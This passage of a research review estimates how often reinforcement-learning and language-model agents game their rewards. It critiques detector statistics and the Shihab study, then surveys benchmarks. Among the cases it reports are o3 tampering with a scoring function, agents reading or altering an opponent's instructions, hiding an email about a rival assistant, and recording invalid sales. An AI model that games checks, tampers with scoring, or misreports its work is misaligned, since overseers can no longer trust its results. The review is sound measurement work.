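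Detectors can also fail before any agent has had a chance to adapt to them. One of Pan and colleagues' detectors, which looked for departures from a trusted policy, did worse than guessing on the pandemic task. Such detectors miss gaming that resembles normal behaviour.

### Outsiders who repeat the work

Independent researchers have no stake in the original result and may notice things that its creators overlooked, but reproducing an experiment takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* is a programmer's account of repeating an experiment from around 2017 in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human feedback. The programmer planned to spend three months on it as a side project, but it took eight and cost about $850 in computing. Near the end, when everything seemed to work, the programmer reran one of the simplest tasks, moving a dot to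 the centre of a square, and the settings that had worked before succeeded in only one of three runs.

One programmer spent most of the time on a project debugging. In one case, training had been failing for a couple of months because the programmer had forgotten to rescale some of the data. The usual check is the accuracy of the network that predicts rewards, and it looked fine throughout. The clue was that the agent learned much better from the differences between video frames than from the frames themselves, for no obvious reason. The programmer recommends recording every available metric and investigating anything confusing, which is also good advice for finding exploits. But none of the bugs in this account was a case of gaming, since they were all in the programmer's own code.

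Repeating an experiment can easily preserve an exploit. An outsider who copies the original reward function and gets the original score will conclude that the result holds up, even if both agents got that score through an exploit. And if an exploit appears in only some runs, a single repetition may miss it. Going by the three Qbert runs, one new run would have about a one in three chance of producing the blinking-platform bug, and it would take eight runs to have a better than 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

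Outsiders sometimes catch gaming. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that a robot could also earn HumanoidBench's rewards by hopping backwards or rocking in place, but it was looking closely at behaviour rather than trying to match a score. Ordinary use can also miss exploits. People had been playing Qbert for decades before the network found its million-point bug, and according to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers didn't know about it, though they had worked on a different version.

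### Counting hacked episodes

Shihab and two colleagues at Iowa State University tried to measure directly how often gaming occurs. They collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments were five Atari games, four simulated robot tasks, three grid navigation tasks and three that the researchers built to provoke gaming (Proxy Trap, Tampering Test and Alignment Challenge). Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and judged that about 459 of them (21.3 percent) involved gaming.

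A separate panel of five specialists had first agreed on a true objective for each environment, such as completing the game in Atari or using energy efficiently for the robots. The three experts who labelled the episodes agreed closely, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers also built six automatic detectors.

| Detector | When it flags an episode |
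|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The ratio of proxy reward to true reward is far from its usual value |
| Proxy optimisation | The correlation between proxy and true reward, over 50 steps, falls more than 0.5 below its level early in training |
| Reward tampering | Ten statistics about the rewards, such as their average and sudden jumps, form an unusual pattern |
| Objective misalignment | Sequences of three actions are much less predictable than usual |
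| Exploitation patterns | The score is far outside the normal range |
| Wireheading | Something has altered the reward calculation or gained access to it without permission |

The specification gaming and proxy optimisation detectors need the true reward, which limits their use outside the laboratory. Most of the others look for unusual behaviour, which isn't always gaming. The reward tampering detector, for instance, sets its threshold at the most unusual tenth of its training episodes, so it would flag about a tenth of them even if no agent had tampered. An agent that discovers a better strategy may also produce unfamiliar sequences of actions. But if most agents use the same exploit, their scores define the normal range, so the exploitation detector doesn't flag them.

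For the 13,091 episodes without expert labels, the researchers counted an episode as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. This gave a rate of 23.7 percent across the whole dataset. Another 18.3 percent of the unlabelled episodes had one or two flags, and the researchers suggest these were often subtle or emerging cases. Counting them would raise the rate to about 42 percent. Shihab treats the detector-based figures as exploratory, warning that they are circular because the detectors supply the labels. The study's main estimate is therefore the experts' 21.3 percent.

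### Does the 21.3 percent hold up?

Shihab reports ten training runs, each with a different random seed, for every combination of environment and algorithm. With fifteen environments and five algorithms, that makes 750 runs. The 15,247 episodes therefore average about 20 per run, of which experts labelled fewer than three.

Twenty episodes is far too few for a whole training run. Irpan writes that simulated robots of this kind need between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn a task. An episode in HalfCheetah normally lasts 1,000 steps, so one run would take between 100 and 10,000 episodes. Shihab also reports that hacking emerges between episodes 200 and 800, which a run of 20 episodes would never reach. In two thirds of cases it emerges gradually, in one example over more than 200 episodes.

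Some of the 750 combinations may not have existed. Two of the algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, choose from a fixed list of actions, while the simulated robots need continuous adjustments to their joints. SAC was originally designed for continuous control and doesn't directly suit Atari. But excluding all the obvious mismatches would still give only about 26 episodes per run.

The most charitable explanation is that the researchers trained for much longer and kept a sample of episodes, in which case the result depends on how they chose the sample. If an agent never games its reward in the first half of a 1,000-episode run and does so in 40 percent of episodes in the second half, a random sample would give a rate of about 20 percent, a sample from the second half would give 40 percent, and one from the first 200 episodes would give zero. Shihab doesn't explain how the researchers picked the 15,247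 episodes or which of those went to the experts. If they sent the experts episodes that looked interesting, 21.3 percent is probably too high.

Shihab also describes the labelled episodes inconsistently. It says the researchers trained a rival detector on "the 2,156 expert-annotated non-hacking episodes", but 2,156 is the size of the entire labelled set, which elsewhere includes about 459 hacked episodes. This may be a writing slip, but it concerns the number the estimate depends on.

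The three environments built to provoke gaming probably did little to raise the overall rate of 21.3 percent. If they supplied a fifth of the episodes and agents gamed all of them, they would account for 20 of those percentage points, but the published breakdown suggests a much lower rate. Experts judged 28.7 percent of Atari episodes hacked, which Shihab calls the highest rate, and 16.2 percent of episodes with simulated robots, the lowest. If each environment contributed equally, the three purpose-built ones can't have averaged more than about 21 percent, and removing them would hardly change the total. Oddly, this means that agents gamed Breakout, Pong and the other Atari games more often than the environments designed to provoke gaming.

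A broad definition may be part of the reason. The experts' cases include "objective misalignment", such as a navigation agent taking an inefficient path, which many people would call mediocre performance. Shihab classes 82 percent of the cases as low to medium severity and fewer than 4 percent as critical. Counting only cases above medium severity lowers the rate from 21.3 percent of episodes to about 3.8 percent, and counting only critical cases lowers it to less than 1 percent.

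The choice of reward function also affects how often agents hack it. In a separate experiment with 600 runs, Shihab reports 31.2 percent less hacking when rewards matched the true objective well than when they matched it poorly. Frequent rewards also led to less hacking than sparse ones. In three simulated applications (a recommendation system, a competitive game and a robot), agents gamed their objectives in 11.6 to 18.7 percent of episodes. The overall rate from any such set of experiments depends on the mix of rewards the researchers chose.

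The paper first appeared in July 2025. Its January 2026 version, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), presents a different method. The method makes controlled changes to whatever an evaluator is scoring, to see whether the score depends on superficial features or bugs rather than real quality. The new abstract still includes the 15 environments, five algorithms and 2,156 labelled episodes, but it omits the other 13,091 episodes and gives no rate of hacking.

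The new abstract also repeats the accuracy figures given for the old detectors. In both versions, the method has a precision of 78.4 percent (the share of flagged episodes that are really hacked) and a recall of 81.7 percent (the share of hacked episodes that it flags). Both also report that the researchers' countermeasures reduced hacking by 54.6 percent. Two different methods would be very unlikely to match to a tenth of a percentage point on all three figures. Either the stress test is largely the old set of detectors under a new description, or Shihab and colleagues carried the old results over to a new method. Either way, 21.3 percent is a poor basis for a base rate, even though it comes from an unusually direct attempt to measure one.

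### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

The detectors' accuracy still helps show how errors distort a measured rate. At the experts' rate of 21.3 percent, 2,130 of 10,000 episodes would be hacked. With a sensitivity of 81.7 percent, the detectors would catch 1,740 of them. These 1,740 make up 78.4 percent of all flags, so the detectors would raise about 2,220 flags, 480 of them on unhacked episodes. Since there are 7,870 unhacked episodes, the false-alarm rate is 6.1 percent. The specificity, the share of unhacked episodes that the detectors correctly leave unflagged, is 93.9 percent.

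A specificity of 94 percent is too low if gaming is rare. The table shows how the same detectors would perform if agents gamed only 2 percent of episodes.

| Out of 10,000 episodes | True rate 21.3% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked and flagged | 1,740 | 163 |
| Hacked but missed | 390 | 37 |
| Innocent but flagged | 480 | 597 |
| Total flagged | 2,220 | 760 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78.4% | 21.5% |

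If agents gamed their reward in 2 percent of episodes, the detectors would flag 7.6 percent, nearly four times the true rate, and almost four in five flags would be wrong. Even if no agent ever gamed its reward, the detectors would flag 6.1 percent of episodes.

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

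For the 7.6 percent, this gives (7.6 − 6.1) / (81.7 − 6.1), the expected 2 percent. Applying the correction to Shihab's 23.7 percent gives (23.7 − 6.1) / (81.7 − 6.1), or 23.3 percent. The figure barely changes because, at such a high rate, the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. The correction assumes that the published error rates apply to the rule of three detectors out of six, but Shihab describes the full system as a weighted vote, which may have different error rates.

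When gaming is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Shihab's estimate of that rate comes from about 1,700 innocent episodes, so even if those were a random sample, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5.0 to 7.2 percent. If a detector flagged 7.6 percent of episodes, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.4 percent. The uncertainty would be greater in a new environment, where a detector tuned on Atari games and simulated robots may raise more or fewer false alarms.

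Experts can reduce this uncertainty by checking a sample of episodes from the new environment. If the true rate of hacking is 2 percent, about one in five flagged episodes would be hacked, and checking 100 of them would give a fair estimate of that share. Missed cases are much harder to measure. The 37 in the table are scattered among 9,240 episodes that the detectors passed, so even an expert who made no mistakes would have to examine about 750 of those episodes to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

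## What traces remain of exploits fixed before publication?

Seven of the 24 practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had fixed an exploit in their latest reward function, but researchers rarely report such fixes in papers.

Exploits fixed before publication often go unreported, partly because they look like any other bug at the time. A researcher may add a penalty to stop a robot shuffling on its knees on the same afternoon as correcting a mistyped learning rate, and think neither change worth reporting. The paper is usually about something else, such as a new algorithm or a robot that climbs stairs, and Lehman and colleagues found that researchers tend to fix irrelevant oddities and forget them.

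Researchers also have no convention of publishing a reward function's history. *CARO* (2026), a paper on making four-legged robots walk more robustly, has an appendix table of 14 reward terms, 11 of them penalties, with their formulas and weights. A reader can rebuild the reward function from the table but can't tell whether the penalty for collisions came from an earlier paper, from common sense or from a robot that had learned to walk on its elbows. Trial and error is so routine that it has a joke name, "graduate student descent", which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions in a footnote. The name is a pun on gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network.

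Some fixes leave indirect traces elsewhere, in programmers' questions, in the release notes of shared software and in the reward functions themselves.

### Problems that programmers ask about

In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) examined 329 Stack Overflow posts and 432 GitHub issues. They found 47 bugs and ended up with 27 clear faults specific to reinforcement learning, which they sorted into 11 types. None of the types was a flawed reward function.

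This partly reflects what Nikanjam and colleagues counted as a fault. To check their list of 11 fault types, they emailed 210 experienced people, and 19 completed a survey. At least 37 percent of respondents had met each type, and 89 percent had met the most common ones, which involve too little exploration or the wrong amount. When asked what was missing, three respondents mentioned the way people define the problem, including evaluation metrics and reward functions. The researchers set these comments aside as "not directly related to faults" in the programs. The one comment they quote is about designing rewards that make learning efficient, so it isn't clear that any of the three had gaming in mind. The survey had no direct question about whether respondents had seen an agent exploit its reward.

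Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, did a larger search and got a different result. They collected 1,120 items from GitHub and 1,667 posts from Stack Exchange, and identified 48 types of fault, eight of which (17 percent) concern the reward function. The studies probably differ because Nikanjam and colleagues focused on mistakes in writing a learning algorithm, while Thomas and colleagues looked at people who apply an existing algorithm to their own problem and so have to write a reward function.

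Most of the eight types have more to do with slow learning than with gaming. They include rewards that are too rare, rewards on the wrong scale and a badly chosen discount factor. The closest to gaming is a reward function that doesn't cover everything the agent might do. Another is a subtle error in potential-based shaping, a kind of shaping that should leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every situation a number, called its potential, and at each step the agent earns the change in potential. Leaving discounting aside, these payments add up to

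total shaping reward = (potential at the end) − (potential at the start)

because everything in between cancels out. If every ending has a potential of zero, the total depends only on where the agent started, so the agent can't increase it. But suppose a robot in a maze has a potential of 10 near the exit, and there is a pit beside the exit that also ends the episode. If the programmer forgets to set the pit's potential to zero, the robot gets to keep about 10 points for falling in.

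The 48 types show what can go wrong but not how often, and they come from a selected sample of posts. Both studies kept only questions with an accepted answer. Nikanjam and colleagues excluded 1,743 questions without one, then checked 207 of these and found that 32 percent had a correct answer that hadn't been marked as accepted. This suggests that about 560 of the excluded questions had been answered correctly, more than the 329 they studied. Thomas and colleagues also dropped every post with "how" in the title, which would exclude "How do I stop my robot from spinning in circles?" On GitHub, they kept only code changes whose description contained the word "fix", and only projects with at least five contributors, among other requirements. These rules would exclude a change called "adjust reward weights" in a student's solo project.

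A bigger problem is that people rarely ask for help when their agent scores high. Nikanjam and colleagues' paper opens with a programmer whose agent was stuck at a low reward because it never explored. An agent that games its reward usually has a high one, so its owner may not notice. An owner who does notice and can fix the reward in an hour has no reason to ask for help. Gaming hardly appears in these studies, but that is poor evidence that it is rare.

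### Corrections to standard tasks

Release notes are a better record of fixes, because people who maintain shared software have to tell users what has changed. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a free collection of reinforcement learning tasks. Gymnasium's best-known robot tasks date from 2016 and run in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. Researchers have used them in hundreds if not thousands of papers, according to the foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*.

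One of these tasks is Hopper, in which a one-legged figure has to hop forwards. The reward for each step is

reward = health reward + forward speed − cost of large actions

The health reward is 1 point. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page defines the figure as unhealthy if, among other things, its torso drops to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which usually means it has fallen. By default, the episode then ends; otherwise it lasts 1,000 steps.

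Until version 5, released in October 2024, the program gave the health reward on every step, including the one on which the figure fell. A hopper that fell on step 20 got 20 points for health, and now it gets 19. One that stays up for all 1,000 steps gets 1,000 points in both versions. The error added only one point per fall, and an agent that fell on step 20 missed 980 points that it could still have earned, so no agent would have learned to fall for the extra point. Even so, the Farama Foundation reports that the correction made learning faster.

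The code also did not match its description. In the Farama Foundation's older documentation for Hopper, the health reward is for steps on which "the ant" is healthy, presumably because somebody copied the sentence from another task. A researcher who read this would have misunderstood the reward the agent was getting.

Other notes describe similar changes.

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks with a penalty for contact forces | The penalty was always zero | The penalty depends on the forces |
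| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 1 point even on the step that ends in failure | The same by default, with an option under which that step no longer earns 1 point |
| AntMaze (reaching a series of goals) | The goal moved before the program calculated the reward | The program calculates the reward first |
| CarRacing | Completing the track counted as an interruption, like a time limit | Completing the track counts as a real ending |

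The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* list the CartPole and CarRacing changes, and its *Release Notes* for a companion collection of robot tasks list the AntMaze correction.

The missing contact penalty is the most serious of these flaws, because a robot could stamp as hard as it liked without being penalized. People seem to have found a problem of this kind from printed numbers rather than from watching a robot stamp. In a GitHub discussion, a user who had printed the output of the Humanoid and Ant tasks asked why most of the values were zero, and another participant considered this important because contact forces are part of the reward. The agent couldn't exploit the AntMaze error, which withheld reward by scoring an ant that had just reached its goal on its distance from the next one.

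These release notes are good evidence that flaws survive in reward functions that thousands of people use, but weak evidence of gaming, because they describe errors in the code without any record of an agent exploiting them. Like Krakovna's list, they can't be used to calculate a rate, and private projects don't publish release notes.

### Why is that penalty there?

Reward functions for walking robots often contain a dozen or more terms. One or two reward the robot for following commands, and the rest mostly penalise particular ways of moving. Termination rules also end the episode early if, for example, the robot's body gets too close to the ground. Any of these terms or rules could have been added to stop an exploit, and a few papers explain why theirs were added.

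*ALLSTEPS* (2020) trained simulated characters to cross stepping stones and rewarded them for progress towards the next stone. The humanoid character moved unnaturally fast to collect this reward. To counter this, the paper added a bonus for every step on which the character's body stayed at least 0.7 metres above its lower foot, and ended the episode if the body dropped below that height. This unusually full account identifies the behaviour, the reward that encouraged it and the fix, so it is good evidence of an exploit, though a mild one.

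*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), about a four-legged robot, also describes problems in earlier training attempts. In some, the robot's joints hit their limits for a single step, so the researchers added a large penalty. In others, its calves scraped the ground when it walked backwards, so they penalised calf contact too. A robot that follows its commands while dragging its calves fits the usual definition of gaming, but it may simply have been clumsy. The same reward function penalises large forces on the feet, partly to avoid damaging the hardware. Without the paper's explanation, readers could not tell that this penalty and the one for scraping had different origins.

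*Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) describes a robot whose behaviour "satisfies the commands" but is "not desirable walking behavior", so the researchers added more reward terms. One term regulates how often the robot steps. Each time a foot lands, the robot loses 0.4 points and gains a point for every second that the foot was in the air. A step of 0.3 seconds loses 0.1 points and a step of 0.5 seconds gains 0.1, which discourages quick shuffling. *CARO*'s table contains nearly the same term, with a threshold of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.4.

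Terms like this one spread from paper to paper. *Revisiting Reward Design* starts from a list of terms used in earlier studies of legged robots. A penalty in a new paper may therefore stem from an exploit that someone else saw years earlier on a different robot. If twenty papers include the same penalty, there may have been twenty exploits, one, or none.

Other explanations of reward terms leave it unclear whether an agent ever exploited the reward. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025), a four-legged robot has to step on a series of targets, and also earns rewards for moving smoothly and keeping its feet from slipping. One term is meant to stop the robot from standing still and collecting those other rewards. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*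 (2025) adds a fourth term to Hopper's three-part reward to prevent "back knee locomotion". In both cases, the researchers may have seen the behavior or anticipated it. If they anticipated it, they corrected a flawed reward that no agent had gamed.

Many penalties in reward functions have nothing to do with gaming. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) penalises jerky movement to make motion smoother and large contact forces to protect the robot's gearboxes. It also discourages dangerous motions that the policy "might learn", which sounds like a precaution. Counting the penalties in published reward functions would therefore greatly overstate the number of exploits.

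A more direct way to test whether a penalty is preventing an exploit is to remove the penalty and train again, as one researcher did by accident.

### Papers that report discarded rewards

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to walk. Bora had taken the reward settings from another robot, which turns using its hips, so a penalty on waist movement seemed unnecessary. Without it, the new robot walked over rough ground with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit on every step. The twist did not show in the logs, and anyone choosing by the logged figures would have kept the twisted robot, which earned a reward of 27.4, compared with 25.7 for the corrected one, and fell in 2.8 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent.

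The same robot crept forwards when told to stand still. Its reward for following a speed command was

reward = exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25)

which is 1 when the speed is exactly right. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot still got 0.85, and at 0.05 metres per second it got 0.99. Moving slightly forwards may have made balancing easier, and even a small benefit of this kind was worth more than the hundredth of a point that it cost. Bora added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed whenever the command was to stand still. Creeping at 0.05 metres per second then cost an extra 0.075 points, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

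Bora also reports seven changes that failed. The robot was supposed to copy a motion in which it lifted one leg, but it kept both feet on the ground. Changing the reward, the starting conditions and the way the robot explored did not fix this. The motion turned out to be impossible because it put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Meanwhile, an automatic check had been making the task harder as though the robot were succeeding. The check averaged the error over all the joints and the whole motion, so it passed a robot whose hip missed its target by 59 degrees.

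Most papers would have included only the final reward and the corrected motion. This paper is about how such measures mislead, which gave Bora a reason to publish the rest. That also makes it another selected case. Bora chose the examples to illustrate an argument, and they come from a single training run on one simulated robot. Still, they show how much can go wrong in one project without appearing in the final reward function.

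Other recent papers report rewards that failed in ways closer to getting stuck than to gaming. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot rewarded for closely matching a commanded speed never crossed the obstacles, so the researchers loosened the requirement to let it slow down and climb. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints unsuccessful reward functions that the language model Claude wrote for simulated walkers. In one, forward speed earns up to 3.5 points a step, scaled by how upright the robot is and how well it faces forwards. If those posture scores run from 0 to 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 points a step. The penalty for ending an episode early is 8 points. The paper suggests that the reward for moving was too weak for the robot to discover walking. Because of such cases, even a complete history of discarded rewards would need sorting before anyone could count exploits.

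Automated reward design could preserve a record of the reward functions discarded before publication. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The arm succeeded 89 percent of the time with the best function and never with the worst. A program can save all eight functions and recordings of the resulting behaviour, so readers could see both the failures and the total number of attempts. Somebody would still have to watch the recordings, because an arm that never succeeds may have found an exploit or may have learned nothing.

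## What rates appear when every language-model run is checked?

A language-model agent reads a task, writes commands, and reads the computer's output before writing more. Because all of this is text, a program can save it as a transcript. People or another language model can then read every transcript in a set and calculate what share of the runs involved gaming.

### One percent or thirty?

METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 before its release in April 2025. In the o3 system card, OpenAI summarises METR's results and reports attempted reward hacking in roughly 1 percent of all task attempts. METR later published a much higher rate for RE-Bench, its collection of AI research tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives that rate as 30 percent of runs and says METR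 found cases through manual inspection and a language-model judge.

If both figures covered the same attempts, at most one in thirty of those attempts could have been on RE-Bench, because a larger share would have pushed the overall rate above 1 percent. METR may instead have counted different runs the second time. Either way, o3 gamed RE-Bench far more often than most other tasks.

One likely reason is access to the scoring code. In one RE-Bench task, where the agent has to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, METR found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs (21 percent). An agent can do this only if it can access the scoring function, and being able to read the function helps. If the scoring happens on another machine after the agent has finished, the agent has to guess how the scoring works.

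The type of goal may matter too. A program can nearly always run faster, so an agent that has honestly sped it up can still score higher by cheating. An agent that has already found the right answer to a question has nothing to gain by cheating. Some of the gap could also come from how easily cheating is detected, because tampering with a timer produces an implausibly fast result, while a copied answer looks like any other correct answer. METR's two rates can't show how much each factor contributed.

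Rates also vary within RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes a one-week student project that reran a task about speeding up model training. A language-model judge classified all ten of o3's runs as gamed. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to three in ten. An average for RE-Bench therefore depends heavily on which tasks it includes and how often the agent attempts each one.

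### Which runs belong in the total?

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 large software projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours each. They tested 13 combinations of language model and agent software, five times per project, and audited all 1,300 runs with the help of a language-model judge that used the same suspicion scale as *Incident-Arena*. In 13.8 percent of runs the agent did something that looked like an attempt at gaming, and in 10.2 percent (132 runs) it submitted work containing a clear exploit. The project's defences caught all 132, so none earned the reward.

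*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tests a method in which a model picks the best of several possible next steps, and checks whether the improvement came from cheating. It checks only the 2,300 attempts that passed, because failed attempts earn no reward. The judge flagged 0.9 percent of ordinary attempts and 0.7 percent of those using the method. This is a sensible way to find out whether cheating inflated the scores, but it provides little information about how often agents try to cheat. The same rule would give a rate of zero for *SWE-Marathon*, where every identified exploit failed.

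Leaving out runs in which the agent barely tried can change a rate just as much. In *BAITBENCH*, the machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the model Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate of gaming, 20.8 percent. But Prasad and colleagues found that 99 of its 178 judged runs contained no experiments, which largely explains the low rate. Among the other 79 runs, the rate was 46.8 percent.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) restricts the total further, to examples in which gaming is possible. In one of its tests, half of the multiple-choice questions include a hint pointing to a wrong answer. A model that always followed the hints would have a rate of 100 percent by this count, and 50 percent if the total included every question. The first rate measures how often the model games when it can, while the second also depends on how many of the questions have hints.

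The overall rate also depends on which models are tested. In *SWE-Marathon*, which gave each of these models 200 runs, GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent, or one run. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together had less than a third of all runs but nearly three quarters of the exploits, so the overall rate of 10.2 percent would have been much lower without them.

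Even when every run is checked, the judge can misclassify some of them. Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because an exploit may leave no trace in the transcript, and they haven't measured how many exploits they miss. But the rates are lower bounds only if the judge rarely flags runs that contain no exploit. Their count of zero successful exploits may also be too low, because an exploit that passed the tests and went undetected by the judge would look like a legitimate success.

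Transcripts are also more reliable evidence of what an agent attempted than of whether the attempt worked. *BenchShield* (2026) found gaming in 314 of 456 runs (69 percent), but the ordinary records were almost never enough to establish whether an attempt had affected the reward. That required extra monitoring while the agent was running.

### Eight ways to look successful

Most of these tests involve programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces a more varied set of eight situations, five of which involve no coding.

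| Situation | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering a rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
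| Hard programming problems | The same |
| Multiple choice with a favoured answer | Choosing a wrong answer because the grader is said to prefer it |
| Multiple choice about actions | Choosing an undesirable action that earns a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the objective at least sometimes in most of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Their developers have since replaced all three.

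The customer-service test can detect gaming that can't be identified from a single transcript, since an agent may have left out the rating link for innocent reasons. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues subtract the share of friendly customers who don't get the link from the share of angry customers who don't. If an agent leaves it out for 40 percent of angry customers and 10 percent of friendly ones, its rate of gaming is 30 percent. The email test makes the same comparison between an email about a rival assistant and one about an unrelated product.

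Both tests count a negative difference as zero, which slightly inflates low rates. Suppose an agent leaves out the link 20 percent of the time whoever the customer is, and researchers run 100 conversations of each kind. The true difference is zero, but chance would make the measured difference positive about half the time. Because the negative results are raised to zero, the average measured rate would be about 2 percent.

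To study the effect of reinforcement learning, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after training to reason. The trained model gamed more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 to 27 percent of runs would be a 170 percent increase. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other trained models. On average, gaming rose by 301 percent in the coding situations and by 43 percent in the others.

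Part of this increase probably reflects greater ability. Some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder situations, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat. A more capable model could therefore cheat more often even if it were no more inclined to.

Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the difference for three of them was within the margin of error. More reasoning also reduced gaming in at least one situation for every model. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other setting.

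The researchers also tried giving models a way out of impossible tasks. In the data-entry test, telling a model to skip any task it couldn't solve reduced gaming to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. It worked less well in programming. Across the three situations with impossible tasks, the option greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's models, but the others gamed about as much as before or slightly more. Some gaming may therefore happen because models have no acceptable way to stop.

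Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The ban nearly eliminated invalid sales but made much less difference in programming. These instructions named the exact exploit the researchers were looking for, which a developer usually can't do in advance. The more general warning in *BAITBENCH* reduced gaming by only about 6 percentage points.

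### Loopholes that report their own use

Judges can disagree about a transcript or miss something in it. Roth and colleagues avoid much of this problem by planting the loopholes themselves and having a program record a case whenever the agent uses one. They took 21 text-based games, such as Wordle and Battleship, and gave the agent access to a small set of simulated files. Some files are harmless, while others contain the solution, reveal a bug in the game, or let the agent read or alter its opponent's instructions.

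The researchers tested 12 models in runs of three games each and counted a run as gamed if the agent used a loophole in at least one game.

| Loophole | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution in a hidden file | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Altering the opponent's instructions | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

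The average across all four is 17.2 percent, but a model's rate for one loophole does not reliably predict its rate for another. In the tests with a hidden solution, o3 had the second-highest rate (29.1 percent), yet it never read or altered an opponent's instructions. It would have ranked among the most honest models on a benchmark made up only of two-player games.

Each model had few enough runs for chance to affect its rate. Judging by the published percentages, most models probably had about 25 runs with a planted bug, so a single run changes the rate by about 4 points. GPT-5.4 exploited the bug in 28 percent of runs and its smaller version in 40 percent, a difference of three runs.

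Because the loopholes are easy to check, Roth and colleagues could also vary the conditions. When they made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models gamed more. Threatening a model with replacement if it lost had little effect. In a series of ten Wordle games with memory carried over from one game to the next, models often played several games before using the hidden solution, but once they had used it they almost always did so again. The rate per run is therefore a poor estimate of the rate per game. If 17.2 percent of three-game runs contain gaming, the share of games that are gamed could be anywhere from 5.7 percent, if each of those runs has one gamed game, to 17.2 percent, if all three are gamed.

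By planting loopholes, researchers can tell for certain that an agent opened a file, but not why. The instructions for Wordle don't forbid looking at other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open one out of curiosity. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. The researchers argue that repeated use and the models' written reasoning often point to deliberate cheating, but the program counts the innocent cases too. It also misses any exploit that the researchers didn't plant.

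The method also cannot show how often agents would game ordinary tasks, because every game in the test has a loophole, while many real tasks may have none that an agent could use. Desai and colleagues cite a finding that over 15 percent of tasks in five major agent benchmarks have a checker that agents can game. If agents exploited those flaws as often as the ones Roth and colleagues planted, they would game about 0.15 × 17.2 = 2.6 percent of runs. But there is no good reason to expect the same rate, because agents in the test cheat less when the solution is harder to find. Roth and colleagues can set that difficulty, from a file whose location the agent is told to an encrypted one among many decoys.

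### The newest rates

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further rates.

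| Model | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

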